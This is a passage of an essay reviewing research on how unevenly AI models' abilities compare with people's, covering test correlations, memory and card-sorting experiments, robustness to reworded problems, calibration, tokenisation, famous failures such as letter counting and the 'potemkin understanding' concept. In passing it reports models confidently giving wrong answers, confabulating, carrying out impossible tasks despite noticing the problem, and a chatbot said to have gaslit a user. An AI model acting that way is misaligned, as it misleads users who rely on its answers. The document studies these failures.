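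The example also shows how Mitchell can be right about what users experience even though the correlations are high. Suppose an employer learns that Model B scored 75 in mathematics and treats the score like a person's. If mathematics and visual puzzle scores correlate at 0.5 in people, the employer should expect Model B to score about 92 on the puzzles, but it scored 25. Someone who had seen the other two models' results would predict 25 exactly. So one skill can be a good guide to another, but only for people who know the usual profile of an AI model.

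### What a fair comparison would need

On the structure test, the studies give no good evidence that AI abilities rise and fall together less than human abilities do. Even after corrections for release date or size, the average correlations are 0.71 in Krakauer's data and 0.48 in Kearns's, and neither is clearly below the human figure. It is harder to say whether AI abilities are more tightly coupled than human abilities, because no study has given people and models the same broad set of tests.

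A fair comparison of people and models would cover memory, vision and speed as well as knowledge and reasoning, with tests that are about equally reliable for both groups. The models would need to be released within a short period, so that general progress didn't inflate the correlations, and trained separately by different developers.

Finding enough independently trained models would be difficult. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Narrowing that range to within 0.1 either way would take more than 200 models, and far fewer independently trained ones are likely to appear in any six months. Researchers could instead calculate the correlations within each short period and then combine them, much as psychologists can combine results from different age groups.

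## Do AI systems fail in ways that people do not?

Ability profiles and correlations between tests are based on total scores, which don't show which questions a system gets wrong or whether it would get the same ones wrong if tested again. Testing whether AI systems fail in ways that people do not requires looking at the mistakes they make within each skill. It also requires comparing each kind of mistake with human mistakes, because people make strange mistakes too.

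### Keeping track of boxes

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that clinicians use with patients, and gave them to ten models and a small group of people. In the working-memory test, a token lies in one of several boxes, and the player opens one box at a time. Once the player finds the token, another appears in a box that hasn't held one yet. The easy version has 8 boxes, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is

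$$S = \frac{T_f}{T}\left(1 - \frac{n_{err}}{n_{valid}}\right)$$

where $T_f$ is the number of tokens found out of $T$, and $n_{err}$ is how many of the $n_{valid}$ guesses were pointless, such as reopening a box that the player had just found empty.

A language model stores nothing between turns, so the testing program sends it the full record of earlier moves each time. Eleven people aged 18 to 29 played from memory, as patients do, and also with the same record in view. The table gives their average scores.

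| Version | From memory | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Text, hard | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Picture and text, easy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Picture and text, hard | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Picture only, easy | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Picture only, hard | 0.89 | 0.96 |

People found the test hard because they had to rely on memory. Everyone who answered a questionnaire afterwards blamed their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. The models had the record in view throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures and text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember it.

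The conclusion about models seems too broad. The text gave GPT-5 no new information about the boxes, so its score of 0.99 suggests that it could manipulate the information well when given it in words. The difficulty may be in extracting information from pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the strongest models mostly made tracking errors, such as reopening boxes, rather than naming boxes that don't exist. But a model that misreads a picture would also reopen boxes. A person with this weakness would resemble DF, the patient whose brain damage impaired her ability to recognise shapes by sight.

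The comparison also can't show whether models would be worse than people at remembering, because no model had to play from memory.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The player is told only whether each match was right, and the rule changes without warning. People averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 with the record, and more models reached the human range on this test than on the others. The weaker models made most of their mistakes after finding the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one they had already ruled out. Psychologists have long counted such errors in people, and patients with schizophrenia do worse on this test than healthy people.

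The strongest models also tended to score worst on the same versions as people did. When Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the ten versions of the box and card tests by score, two people's rankings typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, while the other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative. With only ten versions and 11 people, these figures are rough, and GPT-5's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

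### Do models fail at what people find easy?

The best-known evidence that models fail at easy questions comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong.

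Models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, but no model was reliable across any range of easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60 per cent of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard questions. The easy questions were not trivial, though, since people expected an average person to fail to unscramble "efe" 18 per cent of the time.

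Later studies confirm that the two orders are related, but disagree about how closely. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 questions about the best explanation for something. After an adjustment for the question's length, the share of models that got a question right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, which leaves more than half of the variation in the models' results unexplained. When at least three quarters of the models got a question wrong, 49 per cent of people got it right, compared with 85 per cent when at least three quarters of the models got it right.

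Whether AI models fail where people do seems to depend on the type of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used programs deliberately made hard to read. Four small reasoning models tended to fail on the programs that people found hard, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For models tuned for coding or for following instructions, the correlations were near zero.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model's failures more like people's. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on contest mathematics problems whose difficulty for students was known. They trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity before it starts to write to predict whether it will solve a problem. As they raised the model's reasoning effort, the correlation between the difficulty predicted by the probe and the difficulty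 for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as a growing divergence between what is difficult for the model and what is difficult for people. Part of the fall may come from the probe, however, because the correlation between its predictions and the model's actual success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. A noisier measure of difficulty for the model would match difficulty for the students less well, even if nothing else had changed.

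A low correlation can also arise because a model solves problems that people can't, which is no more puzzling than a calculator's speed. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. Failure on easy items is stranger. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a task of finding words that meet spelling constraints. People readily found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92 per cent of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary.

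AI models also fail at common-sense questions. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 questions, designed to be trivial for people, to eight Claude and GPT models. Every model got the same ten questions right every time and the same three wrong every time. A collection of car-wash-style questions by Wu and colleagues includes traps such as carrying water in a slotted spoon and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight models did so less than 30 per cent of the time. Models fell for the trap more often as the number of irrelevant figures in a question increased.

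Neither study measured how people do. The questions look easy to a reader who knows there is a trap, but people miss traps too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. Wu and colleagues kept questions because models failed them, and a collection of questions chosen because people fail them would make people look foolish. Nearly everyone would probably take the car to the car wash, but nobody has shown that people do as well on the whole collection.

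### Rewording and irrelevant facts

An ability that depends on the exact wording of a question would be odd in a person. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers reported this weakness in AI models solving primary-school arithmetic problems. In an example that Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Adding one such irrelevant clause cut some models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

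In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) generated 4,473 altered versions of the 100 original problems behind that study. The table gives selected results as percentages. In the middle three rows, larger alterations to the text count more.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
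| Reworded | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Contradictory instructions added | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Impossible premise (share flagged) | 7–8 | 7–8 | 7–8 | 47 |

Rewording and irrelevant facts barely affected the two stronger models' performance. None of these models is recent, so the weakness that made *GSM-Symbolic* famous had already faded in good models by 2025, at least for this kind of problem. The original problems have been public since 2021 and may have been in the models' training data. That could help a model ignore the added facts, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini still had trouble with them.

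Contradictory instructions lowered every model's score, but this isn't clearly a reasoning error. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a pupil might also give a wrong answer if a teacher demanded one in an added note.

When a problem had an impossible premise, the three stronger models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number instead of pointing out that the situation couldn't occur. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at the original problems, flagged nearly half of the impossible ones, so a model that is better at arithmetic isn't always better at noticing a senseless question.

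People have a similar weakness. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils calculated an age from the two numbers. The models Golsefid tested would probably have done better on that question, because they flagged more than 90 per cent of problems with essential information missing. Golsefid didn't give the altered problems to people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 7 or 8 per cent.

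### The same question twice

A model can also give different answers to the same question. This is partly by design, since a model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. On the easy picture version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Scores of 0.03, 0.41 and 0.79 would give those figures.

Haznitrama and colleagues also had people play each version three times from memory. About 74 per cent of the variation in their scores came from stable differences between players and between versions. The rest amounts to a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores therefore varied about six times as much as a typical person's, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 in all three runs of the same version, but its scores varied more on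 the hard version, averaging 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

People's scores vary between sessions too, as Salthouse found. What may be unusual about models is how far they can swing within a single skill. Average accuracy conceals this, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a separate measure of consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

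where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of repeated attempts at task $t$ that succeed. Suppose that one system always succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds at every task nine times out of ten. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.64. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first system, but with the second, any answer might be the wrong one.

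Rabanser and colleagues measured the overall reliability of AI systems by combining consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, and how well a system's confidence predicts its success. They found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models released over two years, although the models had become much more capable.

### Knowing one's own limits

Most people who can't read Finnish know that they can't, and would say so if asked to read a Finnish contract. Early language models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and that GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models were not much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones.

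Newer models do decline some questions, but unevenly. The four models in Golsefid's study flagged 92 to 95 per cent of problems with missing information, but only 33 to 67 per cent of those that referred to something made up. Most models also did much worse than people on Li and colleagues' tests of metacognition, one of which measured calibration. A system is *well calibrated* if, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent.

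Sometimes a model points out a problem with a request and then complies anyway. In Wu and colleagues' study, GLM-5.1 did this in 44 per cent of cases and refused in 27 per cent. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the problem directly, without the surrounding task, the models gave sound answers more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, which would make this a failure of performance rather than competence.

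That conclusion is convincing for the cases they re-tested, but in those cases the model had already mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 31 per cent of the impossible tasks without objecting, and several models did so about 60 per cent of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the models also had the relevant knowledge when they didn't object.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe is another way to look for unused knowledge. Given a problem that GPT-OSS-20B will solve and one that it will fail, the probe correctly identifies which is which 78 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 64 per cent at high effort, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contains some information about its chances before it starts writing. The model may not be able to report that information when a user asks.

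Some neurological patients show a similar lack of awareness. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, a person whose left arm is paralysed may insist that it works normally. When asked to clap, the patient may raise only the right hand and maintain that they have clapped. Neurologists call this unawareness of one's own impairment *anosognosia*. People with certain memory disorders, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, *confabulate*, which means they give detailed accounts of events that never happened and believe them. A model's confident summary of a book that doesn't exist looks much like confabulation from the outside.

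People, too, can therefore be confidently unaware of a failure. This unawareness is selective in both people and models. A patient may deny one impairment and freely admit another, and a model may flag a missing number but not an impossible premise. However, patients lose awareness through illness or injury, and their families usually notice that something is wrong. Models ordinarily detect some failures and miss others, and their fluent writing makes this hard to spot. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' answers, the checkers often accepted wrong ones. They were reasonably dependable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where it is easy to see whether an answer is right.

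### Why people mispredict models

People choose what to ask a model partly by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

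This can happen because people see a weak model fail, so they use it only for tasks where it has clearly proved reliable. A strong model's successes encourage them to give it many more tasks, including some that would be easy for a person with the same strengths but are not easy for the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) adds that users can't see in advance where a system is reliable.

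Models mispredict people too. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to rate how hard exam questions would be for students. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and GPT-5 consistently underestimated the difficulty, even when told to answer as a weak student would. Expert human examiners can also underestimate how hard a question is for students.

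### Shared errors and fair comparisons

People also make many of the errors that seem peculiar to machines. For example, they find it harder to judge whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they believe. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found the same weakness in several kinds of model. The models' confidence tended to be higher when they were right, and it was related to how quickly people responded to the same problems. However, people and models made different errors on the more complex Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

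In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, people and models formed the plurals of invented words. Some people and some models turned "sungus" into "sungi", on the pattern of irregular plurals. Models learn from text that people wrote, so it isn't surprising that they acquire some human habits. The people in the study made a wider range of odd mistakes than the models did, since only people made typing errors or turned an invented word into a real one, such as "fomputer" into "computer".

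The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that when people and machines behave differently on a test, the difference may reflect the test conditions rather than their abilities. Firestone wrote about image recognition, where a machine may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people describe what they see in their own words. A fair comparison would put both under the same constraints, or adapt the task so that neither is at a disadvantage unrelated to the ability being tested.

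*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* shows how much test conditions can affect comparisons between people and models. An earlier study had reported that people understood short puzzle statements better than models did. In the replication, people did reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When they had less chance to reread, their accuracy fell below that of a range of models, and GPT-5 made no mistakes. People and some older models also had trouble with the same items, which were about reciprocal actions.

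It is debatable which version is fairer. A model has the whole text available while it answers, so letting people reread gives them the same advantage, and preventing it makes a comprehension test partly a memory test. Whether people can reread doesn't affect the newer models' perfect scores, but the claim that people understand the statements less well than models depends on it.

Equal conditions would also matter for trick questions. Someone who answers a hundred of them in a row will soon start looking for the trick, whereas a model usually gets each one in a separate conversation. Wu and colleagues found that models did much better when the prompt included an instruction to check first whether the task was possible. A fair human baseline would therefore give each person one trick question, mixed in with ordinary ones, without warning.

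The box test comes closer to equal conditions than most of these studies, because people also played with the full record in view. That brought them to 0.99 on the easy picture version and 0.96 on the hard one, while the models' scores on the picture versions ranged from 0 to 1. The conditions still differed in that the models had a limit on how much they could write while reasoning on each turn. But GPT-5 scored 0.99 under the same limit when text came with the pictures.

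## What causes the gaps, and do they close?

AI systems pass the origin test if their gaps have causes with no human parallel. The causes also affect whether the gaps will last, because developers can remove some causes much more easily than others.

### Answers that a computer can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution in 100 attempts, which the program then finds. Without such a program, someone would have to read all 100.

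Metz reports that the technique works well in mathematics and programming but less well in creative writing, philosophy and some sciences, where it is harder to define a good answer. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, the policy researcher Helen Toner adds everyday examples such as scheduling children's summer camps. Scheduling them takes no great intellect, but it is hard to write a program that can score the schedule.

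Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning of this kind may make models' abilities more uneven, and that using more or different text in the first stage of training may make them less uneven. They present this as something developers could measure, not as a finding.

### What developers decide to work on

Developers also choose which weaknesses to fix. Ethan Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, and that the systems' mathematical ability improved rapidly once poor math had become an obvious barrier.

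The tests that companies publish give some idea of their priorities. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examined the 37 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to present three models in late 2025. GPT-5.2 sorted the tests by the abilities involved. Nearly all concerned abilities that AI has partly mastered, such as planning and logical reasoning. Only two clearly involved abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as adapting to unfamiliar rules or working out what a customer is thinking. But companies also have private tests, so the published ones may not represent everything they train for.

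### Letters hidden inside tokens

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that software splits text into *tokens*, which are common chunks of words, so language models don't receive it as letters. To build the list of tokens, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. "Strawberry" might reach a model as three numbers, standing for "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk contains two r's, so the model has to learn that from other text.

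*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in eight models with downloadable weights. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the correct length of an English word 97.7 per cent of the time when it was a single token, but only 46.2 per cent when it was six or more. The words with six or more tokens are also longer, which itself makes counting harder.

Random strings of letters provide better evidence, because Larni and colleagues matched them in length to the English words. The strings break into smaller tokens, with about 1.9 letters each instead of 3.2, so they hide less of the spelling. Most comparisons showed no clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did, even though familiarity would have favoured the English words.

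Tokens are only part of the explanation. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy in counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred in the word than on how the word was split into tokens. People also overlook letters in words they read as units. When asked to count the f's in a sentence, many miss the ones in "of". They can look again letter by letter, whereas a model has to spell the word out first.

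### No lasting memory of a mistake

A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the software saves a note. Mollick considers this a major source of jaggedness.

It also removes the usual way people correct their own weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D and then works harder. A model that gets a D will make the same mistakes tomorrow, and its developer has to notice the problem and retrain it. The nearest human counterpart is the amnesia patient Molaison, but even he could learn some new physical skills through practice.

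### Thinking that leaves no trace

Mineault and colleagues' main argument is that the text, images and code used as training data record what people did, but mostly not the thinking behind it. A published proof, for example, omits the failed attempts. They use the term *cognitive dark matter* for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their list includes metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, common sense, emotional intelligence and the ability to come up with new explanations for observations.

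To illustrate the idea, they asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten times each to write a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but none could reliably complete the task, most often because the puzzles were invalid. In separate sessions, Claude Code, a programming agent, kept using the same failing approach despite repeated feedback, although it had already imported chess software that could have checked the positions.

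The example fits the theory but doesn't test it, because many things could make a model skip a check. Researchers could test the theory by training a model on records of people's thinking and seeing whether the gaps shrink. Mineault and colleagues propose recording eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, with about 500 hours of data as a first milestone.

The theory that the gaps come from missing data can't easily explain errors in vision, such as miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture. Its proponents use a classification that counts visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, and images are plentiful in training data. Yet in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of easy everyday questions, 73 per cent of models' wrong answers involved visual perception.

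### Drilling a model and drilling a person

Human unevenness comes from evolution, practice and injury. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) points out that AI has caught up with humans in several skills that our ancestors' environment rewarded, including face recognition and producing language. Different origins therefore don't always lead to different abilities.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics looks a lot like human practice. S.F. also did one kind of task over and over, and his digit span rose to about 80 while his letter span stayed ordinary. A model can make far more attempts than S.F. did in his 250 hours, but I see no difference in principle between the two ways of producing a peak.

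The more important difference is what the practice builds on. S.F. began with an adult's memory, eyesight and common sense, and kept them through 250 hours of practice with digits. A model has only what its earlier training gave it, so drilling can make it very good at one task while leaving it with a weakness that no healthy adult would have.

The origin test therefore gives a mixed result. The peaks have a close human parallel in skills built through practice. Some of the valleys have causes with only loose human parallels, such as reading text as tokens and having weights that don't change during use. Nobody has established what causes failures of common sense, such as those on the car wash question, so they can't yet count as evidence for either side.

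### Three famous failures

People who think the gaps are temporary can point to famous failures that have disappeared. The best known is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (August 2024) reported that GPT-4o and Claude answered two instead of three. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) says that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time.

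By early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 models answered "strawberry" correctly. But users reported in *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the models also counted three r's when the word was misspelled with four. That August, minimaxir (2025) found that GPT-5 Chat often miscounted the b's in "blueberry". In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) then tested it on "cranberry".

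| Date | Question | Correct answer | System | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | r's in "strawberry" | 3 | GPT-4o and Claude | 2 |
| Early 2025 | r's in "strawberrry" | 4 | Gemini 2.0 models | 3 |
| August 2025 | b's in "blueberry" | 2 | GPT-5 Chat | often wrong |
| April 2026 | r's in "cranberry" | 3 | ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| September 2026 | e's in "seventeen" | 4 | ChatGPT Voice | 3 |

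The last case is weaker evidence about the best models, because an OpenAI employee said that the voice service was using an older model instead of GPT-6 (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The earlier cases suggest that developers partly taught models the answer to one question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that some models had trained on the strawberry question itself.

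In July 2024, Karpathy gave the example of leading models saying that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. It is harder to date when they stopped making this mistake. Metz reported that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out were gone by April 2026, which probably includes this one, though Metz doesn't name it. Children learning decimals often make the same mistake because 11 is bigger than 9.

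The car wash question is more recent. Metz describes an early version from the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman, who found that when a car needed repairs at a shop 50 metres away, chatbots recommended walking there. Jo got the same advice about a car wash in February 2026. ChatGPT's April announcement also included the question, with a car wash 50 metres away, but ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended walking when TechRadar tried it. Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car had to be there. Grok added that the question had become a popular test, so online discussion may have helped it answer.

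Kelly and colleagues provide the best evidence on close variants in late 2026. Their 544 questions form 136 families of four, each built around one easy question. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every attempt, the scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. That model still gave at least one wrong answer in about 10 of the 136 families.

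### The ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI series shows how quickly a gap can close. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. On the original coloured grids, where people averaged 64 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder grids with unfamiliar rules, was one of the two unusual tests in Mineault and colleagues' survey.

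ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Metz reported at the time that an average, untrained person could solve all of them and that leading AI systems had mastered none. Within months, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, and the gap went from very large to roughly zero.

This is stronger evidence of progress than the strawberry fix, since a model can't solve an unfamiliar game by memorising one answer. But Chollet designs each version around what current systems can't do, so a new version will start with a large gap even if AI weaknesses are becoming rarer overall.

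### Why famous failures can't show a trend

The viral questions have the same selection problem. People share a failure because it is funny, developers fix it because it is embarrassing, and then people look for another.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of easy question and a model fails at 500 of them. Each year users make 20 of the failures famous, and developers fix those 20. After a year the model still fails at 480 kinds of question, and users have made 20 of those famous. If better training had instead cut the failures to 50, users could still find 20 to make famous, so the headlines would look the same whether failures had fallen by 4 per cent or by 90 per cent.

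Measuring the trend would require giving the same broad set of secret questions to people and to each new generation of models. The questions would have to be chosen without regard to which ones models fail. Humanity's First Exam partly meets these requirements, because Google DeepMind has published only about a fifth of the questions. However, the company chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be. It also launched a hackathon with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Adding those tasks to a later version would mean choosing questions because models fail them.

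Existing measures of the trend are limited. The jaggedness index fell between two Gemini versions, but on only two tasks. Krakauer's evidence that models' abilities are becoming less closely linked depends on a handful of models. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* found that stronger models varied more from question to question in how many scientific ideas they produced. But the number of ideas has no upper limit, so the spread would tend to grow with the average even if models were no more uneven relative to that average.

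### A gap in long tasks

Mineault and colleagues identify one gap that doesn't depend on viral examples. They describe how success falls as tasks get longer with a curve that is equivalent to

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/t_{50})^k}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $t_{50}$ is the length at which the chance is one half. If $k$ is 1, the risk of a fatal mistake is the same at every moment. If $k$ is smaller, the risk falls as the work goes on, perhaps because the worker notices mistakes and recovers.

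They estimate that $k$ is about 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for people. On a task ten times as long as $t_{50}$, a system with a constant risk of failure would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, the models about 4 per cent and people about 20 per cent. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, $t_{50}$ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the shape of the curve hardly changed, so models did not become more like people in this respect.

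The human figure may exaggerate the difference, because it combines people with different skills. Those who lack the skill for a kind of task fail early, so the rest look increasingly dependable even if no individual's risk of failing falls. The same curves also imply that people do worse than models on short tasks, succeeding about 74 per cent of the time at a tenth of $t_{50}$, compared with about 87 per cent for models.

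### Will the unevenness last?

Forecasts disagree partly because a gap can close in two ways. A model's weakest abilities could reach the human level, or all its abilities could become about equally strong. Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that AI will close the gap in the first way, because human abilities are mostly fixed while AI's are growing. AI could still be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks, yet do it better than any person. Such a system could be as jagged as ever by Morris and colleagues' index.

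Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but say a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. Toner also thinks jaggedness may continue, for reasons beyond the difficulty of checking answers. Some work depends on context that is hard to put into text, such as knowing which of a university's financial guidelines are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Some involves people who are trying to make the system fail, and some requires physical experience. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but is more interested in which tasks it will surpass them at first and which later.

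Mollick predicts that AI's abilities will even out in sudden jumps rather than gradually. For example, AI could summarise a book before it could make attractive slides about it, and better image generation then closed that gap almost at once. Mollick thinks the lack of lasting memory may be harder to fix than researchers expect, and that AI might therefore never be able to do all the work humans do.

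The main opposing argument, as Toner describes it, is that AI will close its own gaps once it can do AI research. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering work slows much machine-learning research, so a model that is very good at coding could speed it up even if it had few new research ideas. How much it would help depends on whether it is good at the steps that slow the research down.

Such a model could speed up research in general and still leave a particular gap open if closing that gap required a new idea rather than more engineering. Lasting memory may be such a gap.

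## Do AI failures show that general understanding is missing?

When a model that is good at advanced mathematics recommends walking to the car wash, some people conclude that it doesn't really understand mathematics either. Their argument has three steps:

1. Someone who understood X would not fail at Y.
2. The model fails at Y.
3. So the model's success at X does not come from understanding.

An AI model might explain a concept but fail to use it, or do advanced mathematics but fail to count correctly. Such a failure shows that general understanding is missing only if having the first ability means having the second, in AI models as well as in people. This seems obvious because hardly any person who can explain what an even number is thinks that 7 is one. A system that learned in a very different way might not follow the same pattern.

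### Mitchell's and Sutskever's arguments

Mitchell argues that models make bizarre and unpredictable errors, generalise badly and have no grounded connection to truth. She concludes from this jaggedness that if models have internal pictures of the world at all, those pictures are not like ours. This conclusion is weaker than step 3, because a picture unlike ours could still be a good one.

Her explanation is that people learn by acting on the world, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text. People are also curious, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. These are reasons to expect a difference, but they don't show how large it is.

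Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. Sutskever wasn't saying that models understand nothing, since he had argued in 2023 that a network has to learn about the world, including people's hopes and motivations, to predict text accurately. A system could learn a lot about the world and still be bad at applying that knowledge to new situations.

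People's learning doesn't always carry over either. S.F.'s practice with digits didn't help him with letters, but his trick was based on running times, so nobody would expect it to work for letters. A model's failure to apply a concept it has just explained correctly is more surprising.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. They first ask why a short exam can show that a person understands something. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people's misunderstandings are few and consistent. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

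To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f$ that labels each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

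A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the right concept, but this is guaranteed only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. In that case, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that the model understands the concept.

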